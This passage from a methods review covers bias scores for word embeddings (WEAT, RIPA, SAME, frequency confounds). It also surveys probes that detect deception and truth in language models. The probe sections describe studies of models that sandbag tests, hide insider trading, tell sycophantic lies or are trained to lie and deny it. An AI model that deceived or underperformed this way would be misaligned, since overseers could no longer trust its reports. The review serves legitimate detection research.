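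The choice of scoring formula made a bigger difference. Du and colleagues compared three ways of turning the vectors into a score, and for most words the formulas ranked the gendered pairs differently from high to low. Across words, though, the scores from any two formulas had a correlation between 0.84 and 0.92.

Their result for word lists seems at first to contradict Zhang and colleagues. They used 23 gendered pairs and found acceptable consistency between them, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7 in most conditions. Alpha depends on how many items there are, however. If k items have equal variance and an average correlation of r with one another:

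α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when r is only 0.09. The average over 23 pairs can therefore be quite steady even when any two pairs barely agree, so both papers can be right. This is a good reason to average over many pairs, but averaging does not reduce an error that all the pairs share. The consistency of a list can also change from one text to another. Eight words for mathematics gave consistent scores in an embedding trained on a science forum and inconsistent ones in an embedding trained on a history forum.

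### Probes trained on one kind of text

For a probe, the contrast examples are the labelled statements or conversations in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on honest and deceptive replies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance level. The probe scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about concealing insider trading, and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Probes trained on those datasets scored at least 0.93 on insider trading and 0.87 on sandbagging, so the activations contained information that distinguishes deceptive replies from honest ones.

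Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction in the same role-play data. They split the activations into 100 components and searched for a small subset, usually 8 to 15, on which a probe trained on role-play did well on other datasets. Scores on the two harder datasets rose from 0.71 to 0.93 and from 0.61 to 0.83. These scores are an upper limit because they used labelled examples from the new datasets to choose the components, though they trained the probe's weights only on role-play. The role-play data was therefore consistent with a direction that transfers, but ordinary training found one that doesn't.

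Yoo and Skapars cite *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) as further evidence that probes generalise unevenly. The paper's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and most were trained only on short prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. The main cause was the averaging, not the direction, because so much harmless text diluted a signal that was still there. Another probe, with weights trained in the same way, used the highest running average along the prompt instead. It missed only 2% of the long attacks, although it also raised false alarms on 14% of harmless long prompts. It is therefore worth checking how a probe combines its scores before blaming the examples for a failure like this.

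A deception probe's performance depends more on the wording of the instructions used to train it than on the facts. A common method is to give a model the same factual sentence twice, once after "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest", and train the probe to tell the two apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and which words the probe read from. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

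Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the labels in this recipe record which instruction the model received, so the probes may instead be recognising instructions. On one dataset, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know, the probe trained with the standard instructions scored 0.37, worse than guessing. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers an awkward question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe marked the answer as deceptive, perhaps because it went against the assigned role. Using instructions about being dishonest under pressure instead raised the score on that dataset to 0.70.

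Lies are a harder test for detectors when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. One of them assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. It then says that it has no information about the user's gender, although its written reasoning shows that it believes otherwise. On prompted lies, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained lies, two earlier detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe that uses a follow-up question to the model reached 0.65. One would expect roughly this pattern if the earlier detectors had learned to recognise prompts that ask for lies. Cooney and colleagues also corrected a code error behind a well-known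 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which lowered the probe's reported detection rate, at a 1% false alarm rate, from at least 96% to 73%.

Probes for truth do better, within limits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But its AUROC was only about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's. It did no better when the user had asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on those inverted examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe had learned something about truth, but with the sign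 reversed.

### Three reasons for failure on new examples

A direction can fail on new examples because the original set was too small, because every example in it shared a shortcut, or because the direction's name covers more than one concept. These causes need different remedies, and a researcher can partly tell them apart by splitting the original set in half and extracting a direction from each half.

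| Cause | Directions from two halves of one set | Result on a set built differently | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Disagree | Poor | More examples of the same kind |
| A shared shortcut | Agree | Poor or reversed | Examples where the shortcut and the concept come apart |
| Several things under one name | Agree | Good for some kinds, poor for others | A separate direction and name for each |

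Small samples are probably not the main problem with truth and deception probes. The probes of Ying and colleagues scored above 0.95 on new statements of the kind they were trained on. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe directly on each of their ten test datasets, and nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.99. Random seeds matter little, as with embeddings. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best start typically lowered the error by 0.003, while the best type of probe beat a simple linear one by about 0.04.

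Azaria and Mitchell trained an early truth probe on true and false statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested it on negations of statements from its training data, it misclassified them, as Natarajan and colleagues recount. Suppose a probe has learned a shortcut, such as detecting whether "Paris" and "France" belong together. It will correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but it will also label "Paris is not in France" as true. Testing it on more statements without "not" would not reveal the mistake. Bürger and colleagues later explained the failures on negation with two directions for truth instead of one, as Ying and colleagues describe.

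A probe that has learned a shortcut can also pass a test on new subjects if the examples keep the same format. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about another, such as science, with an AUROC of 1.0. However, all the examples followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the problem by generating sentences with known sentiment, subject, tense and voice. To control the shortcut, they made two of these properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often in the training data. Probes distinguished the two until the correlation reached about 0.5, then got worse. When two properties always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions.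 In theory, even a couple of examples that have one property without the other can be enough, so a few well-chosen exceptions may be more useful than thousands of ordinary examples.

Showing that a concept is really several things is harder. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. They conclude that a general direction for truth exists and that narrow training had failed to find it. But the activations have 8,192 dimensions, enough for a probe to add together several unrelated directions, one for each dataset. They raise this possibility themselves. A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and then try the probe on it. If it works, the kinds probably have something in common. If it fails for every kind in turn, "deception" may be a collection of different things.

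### Facets or noise

People who use these measures can reply that different word lists should give different results. Gender includes grammar, family roles and stereotypes about personality, so it would be odd if "mother" and "father" captured the same part of it as "guy" and "gal". On this view, the fact that the pair "mother" and "father" better matches the list of desirable traits is a discovery about parenthood rather than a fault in the method.

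One way to test the reply is to change only the capitalisation of a pair, since no facet of gender depends on it. Zhang and colleagues also compared each gendered pair, such as "she" and "he", with its capitalised form. With the simplest score, the two forms' average agreement about occupations was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.45 between different pairs. The worst case was "gal" and "guy", at 0.03, but "Guy" is also a man's name. If changing the capitals lowers agreement about as much as changing the pair, much of the disagreement between pairs is probably noise.

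Real facets should also persist when the researcher repeats the measurement. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and white lies. When they split each test dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The probes' rankings on the two halves were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.99 on one dataset but only 0.20 on another, so the differences between probes were much less reliable on the second.

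The strongest support for a facet is a prediction made in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each type of deception and tested whether the matching probe did best on them. The matching probe ranked in the top three of 16 for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. This is some evidence for distinct types, but many probes did well on several of the datasets, so part of what they detect must be common to different types. The evidence is better for sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues found in three Llama models that truth probes transferred worse to sycophancy after the models were trained as chat assistants than before. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Qwen models behaved similarly, and random error would be unlikely to shift the scores in the same direction each time.

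### Building and comparing two sets

Anyone who wants to name a direction should build at least two sets of contrast examples and keep them as independent as possible. A second set that reuses the first one's template will share its shortcuts. Ideally, different people write the sets in different formats and include cases where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as negated statements or lies told without instruction. Researchers should also publish the full lists. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the complete word list for one of the papers they surveyed, and for several others they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment.

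The next step is to score the same items with each set and report the spread, including how many items change sides. A single average would have hidden that three-quarters of the occupations scored as male with some pairs and female with others. The same applies to steering vectors built from different kinds of prompts.

The researcher should then report the cosine between the two directions, next to the cosine between directions from two halves of the same set. If the halves have a cosine of 0.6, then 0.5 between sets is about as good as one could hope for. If the halves have a cosine of 0.95, it points to a real difference. For probes, Ying and colleagues recommend a weighted version:

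cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so unlike an ordinary cosine, it doesn't depend on the units of each dimension. In their experiments it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Part of this success is guaranteed by the setup, because one of the two probes was trained on the test dataset and almost reproduces its labels, so any probe that correlates with it must do well there too.

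Finally, researchers have to test each direction on the other set's examples, because a direction learned from set A can work on set B even when the one learned from B fails on A. If both tests succeed, there is some support for giving the two directions the same name. A probe that was trained on instructed lies and misses sycophantic ones should be called a detector of instructed lies.

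## Turning vectors into a bias score

After choosing the contrast examples, a researcher still has to combine many cosines into one number, and the formula can exaggerate or hide a difference. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a good example because two groups of researchers have worked out mathematically what its scores can and cannot show.

### The WEAT formulas

WEAT uses four lists of words. The target lists X and Y have equal length and might contain jobs that people think of as male and jobs that they think of as female. The attribute lists A and B might contain male words and female words. In the version that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe, each target word w first gets a score:

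s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w is closer on average to the words in A. The test statistic compares the two target lists:

S(X, Y) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size, which most papers quote, compares averages instead of sums and divides by a standard deviation:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all target words

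The last part is a permutation test. The program pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger S than the real one:

p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) > S(X, Y)]

With GloVe vectors, the test of flowers and insects against pleasant and unpleasant words gave d = 1.50 and p below 10⁻⁷. The test of male and female names against career and family words gave a larger effect, 1.81, but a less extreme p-value, below 10⁻³. The flower test had 25 words on each side and the name test had only 8, so the permutation test had far fewer ways to split the names. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that a large effect size in a permutation test doesn't guarantee stronger significance.

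The p-value also has a narrower meaning in WEAT than in psychology. The Implicit Association Test has human subjects, so a small p-value suggests that the result would hold for other people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the "subjects" in WEAT are words, so a small p-value means that few other groupings of the same words would give such a large difference. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with another body of text.

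### Large effect sizes from tiny differences

Consider two made-up embeddings with two target words on each side.

| Embedding | Scores in X | Scores in Y | Difference in means | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.011, 0.010 | 0.001, 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 1.99 |
| Wide | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.89 |

The difference in means is twenty times larger in the wide embedding, but its effect size is less than half as large. In the narrow embedding, the words within each list have almost the same score, so nearly all of the variation lies between the lists. The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. The sample version divides by one fewer and would give effect sizes of 1.72 and 0.77, so papers should state which one they used.

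WEAT's effect size also shouldn't be read on the usual scale for Cohen's d, where 0.8 counts as large. A common form of Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, which includes the gap between the lists. If D is the difference in means divided by the spread within the lists, then for lists of equal length:

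d = D / √(1 + D²/4)

The narrow embedding has D = 20 and the wide one has D = 1. As D grows, d approaches 2 but never exceeds it. The published d values of 1.50 and 1.81 correspond to D of about 2.3 and 4.3, so they look closer than they are.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examined the extreme case of one target word on each side. If the two words have scores s₁ and s₂, their mean lies halfway between them and each is |s₁ − s₂|/2 away from it, so that is the standard deviation:

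d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

This proof assumes nothing about the embedding except that the two scores differ. The size of the difference cancels out, leaving only its sign. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed the consequences with words that have no obvious gender.

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p | Their reading of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
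| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | door is more male |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | door is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.0 | dog is more male |
| dog, cat | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.0 | dog is more female |

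A difference of 0.001 between "dog" and "cat" gets the same effect size as one of 0.063. The p-values in this table don't measure significance, although Ethayarajh and colleagues call the associations with p = 0 highly significant. Two words can be split in only two ways, the original one and its reverse, and reversing the words changes the sign of S. If S is positive, neither split gives a larger value, so p = 0. If S is negative, the reversed split gives a larger value, so p = 0.5. No other result is possible unless the two words' scores are equal.

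The "inconclusive" rows therefore come from the order of the attribute words. If "boyish" came before "girlish", the same vectors would give an effect size of 2 and p = 0, and "door" would again be more male. Only the rows for "masculine" and "feminine" and for "woman" and "man" actually conflict. Word pairs also disagreed in the tests on occupations, but here the effect size makes each answer look as strong as possible.

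Part of the trouble with p is that the formula uses a "greater than" sign, which leaves out differences equal to the observed one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe the test in words as counting those too. Under that rule, the p-values in the table would be 0.5 and 1. A test that counts the original split needs at least four words on each side to get p below 0.05, because four words a side can be split in 70 ways and three in only 20. The flower and career tests had enough words, so this fault does not affect them.

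### Unequal word frequencies

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT can give a gender score to a neutral word if the attribute words differ in frequency. They call a word w neutral between "he" and "she" if the co-occurrence table has equal entries for w with each of them. For skip-gram word2vec, this means w is equally likely to appear near either word.

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, that each word's current-word and neighbour vectors are the same up to a common scale factor, and that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of its frequency. The third assumption comes from earlier theory and experiments.

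Under the first two assumptions, a neutral word has the same dot product with "he" as with "she". But a cosine also divides by the lengths of the vectors:

cos(w, he) − cos(w, she) = (w · he / |w|) × (1/|he| − 1/|she|)

Under the third assumption, the lengths are equal only if "he" and "she" are equally frequent. If they aren't, the neutral word gets a nonzero score unless its dot product with both words is zero.

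For example, suppose the vectors for "he" and "she" have lengths 4 and 5, and "door" has length 2 and a dot product of 4 with each. The cosines for "door" are 0.5 and 0.4, so its score is 0.1 towards "he". If "curtain" also has length 2 but a dot product of 3.8 with each, its score is 0.095. Both words are neutral, but a WEAT that compares them returns an effect size of 2.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their formula doesn't support "systematically", because a difference in length can also hide a real association. In the same example, a word of length 2 whose dot product is 4 with "he" and 5 with "she" has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so its score is zero even though it is more likely to appear near "she".

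The assumptions hold only approximately, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a huge table exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most texts. There is less reason to expect lists of pleasant and unpleasant words to have similar frequencies.

### When the score is zero despite bias

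In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) asked whether WEAT scores can detect bias and measure how much there is. They set two requirements. A score should have the same highest and lowest possible values whatever the attribute words, so that researchers can compare models. It should also equal its "no bias" value only if every target word is equally similar to both groups.

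The word score s fails the first requirement. Let g be the average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors, after scaling each vector to length 1. Then:

s(w, A, B) = |g| × cos(w, g)

The largest possible score is |g|, which depends on how far apart a model places the male and female words. If |g| is 0.4 in one model and 1.0 in another, a score of 0.2 is half the maximum in the first and a fifth in the second. The proof uses only the definition of cosine, so it applies to any vectors, including activations. Scores for different words in the same model are still comparable, as long as the attribute lists stay the same.

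Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. If a model hardly distinguishes "he" from "she", perhaps all its gender scores should be small. Rescaling them to a common maximum would discard that information.

The effect size fails the second requirement. Suppose "engineer" and "plumber" have scores of 0.3 and 0.1 towards male words, and "nurse" and "secretary" also have scores of 0.3 and 0.1. All four jobs lean male, but the two lists have equal averages, so d = 0. The effect size is also zero if each list contains one job at 0.3 and one at −0.3, because the associations cancel. If all the target words have the same score, as in a perfectly fair embedding where every score is zero, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

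This result depends on a strict definition of bias, under which a set of words is biased if any single word is closer to one group than to the other. Two cosines from real text are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every set of words is biased in this sense. WEAT could be defended on the grounds that it tests for one stereotype, that X goes with A and Y with B, and should return zero when this pattern is absent. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify reading a low score as a sign of fairness, for example after an attempt to remove bias. Schröder and colleagues accept that WEAT can confirm a suspected stereotype but say that it cannot prove the absence of bias.

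They also proved that the effect size d always lies between −2 and 2 when X and Y have the same number of words. It reaches 2 whenever all the scores in X are equal and all those in Y are equal but lower. For example, if the two words in X score 0.9 and the two in Y score 0.8, d is 2 even though all four words lean strongly the same way.

Schröder and colleagues measured the gender scores of stereotypically male and female job titles in the language model DistilBERT. A smaller selection of titles separated the two groups more clearly than a larger one, but had a lower effect size. Even perfectly separated groups can have a small effect size. If one of 25 stereotypically male titles scores 1, the other 24 score just above zero, and all 25 stereotypically female titles score just below zero, the effect size is only about 0.29, because the one extreme title accounts for most of the standard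 deviation.

### RIPA and SAME

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement called the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of attribute words a and b, it is the dot product of the target word with the direction between them, scaled to length 1:

RIPA(w) = w · (a − b) / |a − b|

RIPA avoids the frequency problem because it does not divide by the lengths of w, a and b separately. Under the proof's assumptions, RIPA for skip-gram word2vec equals a constant times log[p(w | a) / p(w | b)], where p(w | a) is the probability of finding w near a. If w is equally likely to appear near a and b, its score is exactly zero, however common a and b are.

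RIPA can be interpreted in terms of the training text, so Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare a word's gender association in Wikipedia with its association in an embedding trained on Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average size of the association was about the same in the text (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05, where negative values indicate a female association. Words with a gender in their meaning, such as "queen", also became more gendered.

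This is evidence that training can amplify stereotypes already in the text. The comparison relies on estimated constants, but a wrong constant would mostly rescale all the words together, and the neutral words showed no increase. A bigger concern is that the stereotyped words came from the analogies of Bolukbasi and colleagues, so they were on the list because they were strongly gendered in another embedding. Some of the increase may be due to this selection.

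RIPA is also limited to embeddings that compress a co-occurrence table, and even for GloVe its meaning is less clear because the training adds learned terms. It has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occur together in the text, which can't be determined from the vectors alone. They add that WEAT's p-value doesn't account for this either. RIPA's range also depends on the length of the target word's vector, so a word with a longer vector can get a larger score.

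They expected the choice of word pair to matter little, so that "king" and "queen" would give nearly the same result as "man" and "woman". This holds if all the pairs have the same difference vector, but the difference vectors of the ten gendered pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested were far from identical.

An earlier draft of the work by Schröder and colleagues, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), raises a different objection to RIPA. The draft questions whether vector length matters for fairness, since some applications, such as grouping similar documents, use cosines directly. It proposes a score called SAME, which later got a paper of its own, *The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2022). For one word and two attribute lists, SAME divides the WEAT word score by its largest possible value:

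SAME(w) = s(w, A, B) / |g| = cos(w, g)

The result always lies between −1 and 1. For a set of words, SAME averages the absolute values, so male and female associations cannot cancel. If |g| = 1, the narrow embedding scores 0.0055 and the wide one 0.25, the same order as their raw differences. The draft also recommends reporting the signed average (skew) and the standard deviation of the word scores (stereotype). In the example where all four jobs lean male, the skew is positive even though the WEAT effect size is zero.

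To test the scores against a known answer, Schröder and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 330 times on sentences about 258 occupations, varying how often each occupation appeared with "he" or "she". The word scores from WEAT and SAME, which differ only by a constant factor within one model, had an average R² of about 0.4 with the planted associations. The models' probabilities for filling in the missing pronoun did better. SAME's rescaling made scores somewhat steadier between models. When five models had the same planted associations, the spread of their word scores differed by about 15% with WEAT and 12% with SAME.

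Dividing by |g| can inflate scores when the two attribute lists hardly differ, like the surname lists that Antoniak and Mimno criticised. If such lists give |g| = 0.01, a trivial word score of 0.002 becomes a SAME score of 0.2. Random noise also never averages out to zero, because SAME takes absolute values. In 300 dimensions, words pointing in random directions would have an average SAME score of about 0.05.

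SAME resembles Direct Bias, an older score by Bolukbasi and colleagues that also averages absolute cosines with a gender direction. But Direct Bias uses the line of greatest variation, called the first principal component, instead of the average difference. If two pairs have differences of (2, 4) and (2, −4), the average difference is (2, 0), but the line of greatest variation is vertical. A word on the vertical axis would get the maximum Direct Bias, although on average it is equally similar to both groups.

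Schröder and colleagues found a milder form of this in a BERT model, where two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the direction. Their fine-tuned models also gave better word scores with the average difference than with the principal component. The same fault can affect RIPA, which also uses a principal component when it combines several pairs, and any steering vector or probe direction that a researcher extracts this way instead of by averaging.

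### Standardised results for probes and steering vectors

Researchers seldom use WEAT for probes and steering vectors, but they often report results as standardised differences, AUROC or cosines between directions. Each of these leaves out absolute size, and some leave out other information too.

A standardised difference for a probe depends on how varied the test texts are. Suppose a deception probe gives deceptive texts an average score 0.2 higher than honest ones. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standardised difference is 2. If more varied texts raise that standard deviation to 0.4, the standardised difference falls to 0.5, although the gap is still 0.2. A test set that follows a single template can therefore make a probe look much better than a more varied test set would.

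The same problem can affect steering results. Suppose a steering vector raises the probability of a flattering answer from 0.010 to 0.012, and this probability has a standard deviation of 0.001 across prompts. The effect is two standard deviations, which sounds large, but the vector adds only two flattering answers per thousand.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 for the narrow embedding, where every word in X scores higher than every word in Y, and 0.75 for the wide one. It would not change if every score were a thousand times larger or smaller, or if the same amount were added to every score. Such a shift does matter for a probe that flags texts above a fixed threshold. Suppose honest texts score −2 and −1, deceptive texts score 1 and 2, and the threshold is 0. If a new topic adds 5 to every score, the honest texts score 3 and 4 and the deceptive ones 6 and 7. The AUROC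 is still 1, but the probe now flags every honest text as deceptive.

The cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their lengths. Suppose one honesty vector comes from short questions and another from long conversations, and their cosine is 0.9. If their lengths are 2 and 20, adding three times each vector changes an activation by 6 or by 60. For activations with a typical length of 100, the first change is small and the second is very large. Some researchers may prefer to scale every steering vector to length 1, but readers then can't tell how large a change the multiplier α makes relative to the activations unless the researchers also report how long the activations are.

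| Reported figure | What it leaves out | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference | The size of the gap | Difference in means, standard deviation and its formula, number of items |
| AUROC | The size of the gap, and any shift in all the scores | Average score for each group, and error rates at a threshold fixed in advance |
| Cosine between directions | The length of each direction | Both lengths, and the typical length of an activation |
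| Steering multiplier α | The length of the vector and of the activation | Length of αv divided by the length of h, and the change in the model's answers |

Scores are standardised because the units of activations are arbitrary, so a raw gap needs a reference, such as the typical length of an activation in the same layer. The arbitrary units also affect cosines between probes and steering vectors.

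The probabilities of a model's answers are easier to compare because they have the same scale in every model. Kurita and colleagues used them to measure bias in BERT, for example the probability that BERT fills the blank in "___ is a programmer" with "he". If adding a vector raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.60, a reader can judge the size of the change without knowing how long the vector was or how much the scores varied.

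## Ruling out word frequency and answer probability

A correctly calculated bias score can still measure something other than bias if there is a confound, another variable that could produce the same score. Word frequency was a serious confound for word embeddings. For language models, the confound may be the probability that the model already assigns to each answer. Researchers exposed both by creating data in which the confound was not correlated with the concept.

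### Gender bias in shuffled text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested whether a word's gender score depends on how common the word is. They scored words with WEAT's word score, using eight female and eight male words. They grouped the vocabulary by frequency and calculated an effect size for each group by dividing its average score by its standard deviation. In a widely used GloVe embedding, the 3,000 or so most common words leaned male, with large effect sizes, and rarer words leaned female.

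Common words might score as male because they really do appear in more male contexts. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion in total. They did this five times and averaged the results. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys its contexts, so no stereotype remains to be measured. Common words still scored as male in both word2vec and GloVe embeddings trained on the shuffled text. The effect sizes were large for words that occur about 10,000 times or more, roughly 11,800 of the 222,000 words in the vocabulary. With GloVe, rare words also scored as female on average.

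This is probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" 3.5 million times. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, found that common words in shuffled text have high cosines with one another. Their random contexts are so varied that little except frequency shapes their vectors. A common word may then lie closer to "he" than to "she" just because "he" is more common. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already proved that unequal frequencies can give a neutral word a gender score.

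Shuffled text doesn't show how much this matters in real text, so in the companion paper Valentini and colleagues also changed the frequency of one word without shuffling the text. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until "he" occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still occurred more than three million times. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences used "he" in much the same contexts as before, so the gender scores of about 4,400 words should have stayed roughly the same.

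With GloVe, the scores changed a great deal. Common words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". With word2vec, only the scores of common words shifted. With FastText, which also uses parts of words, every word eventually scored as female. Valentini and colleagues found the same thing when they measured ethnicity with "african" and "european", and wealth with "rich" and "poor".

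They suggest choosing female and male words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match. Both are difficult with long word lists. Another option is to skip the vectors and calculate from word counts how much more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones, the ratio that RIPA approximates. On the shuffled text, this measure leaned slightly male, but by about the same amount at every frequency, so it didn't make common words look more male than rare ones. Because it only counts words that occur near each other, it can miss an association that runs through synonyms, which embeddings can pick up.

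### Racial bias and the frequency of names

Frequency can also create a false link between an embedding and the world outside it. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, compared the language of 214 US metropolitan areas, using 1.12 billion tweets. They trained one word2vec embedding on about a million tweets from all the areas, then trained a copy for each area further on 500,000 local tweets. They ran the WEAT of Black and white names against pleasant and unpleasant words on each copy, and averaged the scores over five repetitions.

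They then compared the WEAT scores with five other measures for the same areas: implicit bias from the Implicit Association Test, explicit bias from ratings of how warmly people felt towards each group, two measures from surveys of white respondents, and residential segregation. The table gives the standardised association between each measure and the WEAT score, where a higher WEAT score means more anti-Black bias.

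| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Poverty, education, region and others | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

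All five associations were statistically significant, both without controls and after van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. Three of the five had the wrong sign: areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias according to WEAT. None of the five was significant once they controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones.

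Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together, so rare names end up nearer to unpleasant words. Black names are rarer on Twitter where fewer Black people live, so WEAT scores indicate more bias in those areas.

They call the measured bias "a complete methodological artifact", which is a little too strong. The association with segregation is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls, and an association that is no longer significant isn't necessarily zero. Controlling for name frequency could also remove a real association along with the false one, if people in areas with few Black residents do write about Black people more negatively. A better test would be to delete tweets until the names are equally common in every area, as Valentini and colleagues did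 with "he".

### The probability of an answer

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make the typical claim that language models encode correctness as a direction and hold more information about it than their outputs use. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, which they then used to choose between answers to new questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 41% when they chose the answer whose wording the model assigned the highest probability, and 61% when they used the direction.

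Correct answers usually differ from wrong ones in a second way, because a reasonably good model finds them more probable. Yu and colleagues argue that this is what such directions follow. They define an answer's mass as the total probability that the model gives to all continuations that yield it:

m(a) = sum of P(y | question) over all continuations y that give the answer a

An answer's mass can differ from the probability of any one wording. Suppose a model asked for 7 × 8 gives a probability of 0.30 to "56", 0.20 to "The answer is 56", 0.10 to a worked solution that ends in 56, and 0.35 to "54". The most probable single reply is "54", but the mass of 56 is 0.60.

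For free-form answers, Yu and colleagues estimated mass by generating many replies and counting how often each answer appeared. For multiple-choice questions, they labelled the options with letters and read the model's score for each letter. They averaged the scores over different option orders, so that no option gained from its position, and scaled the results to add up to 1.

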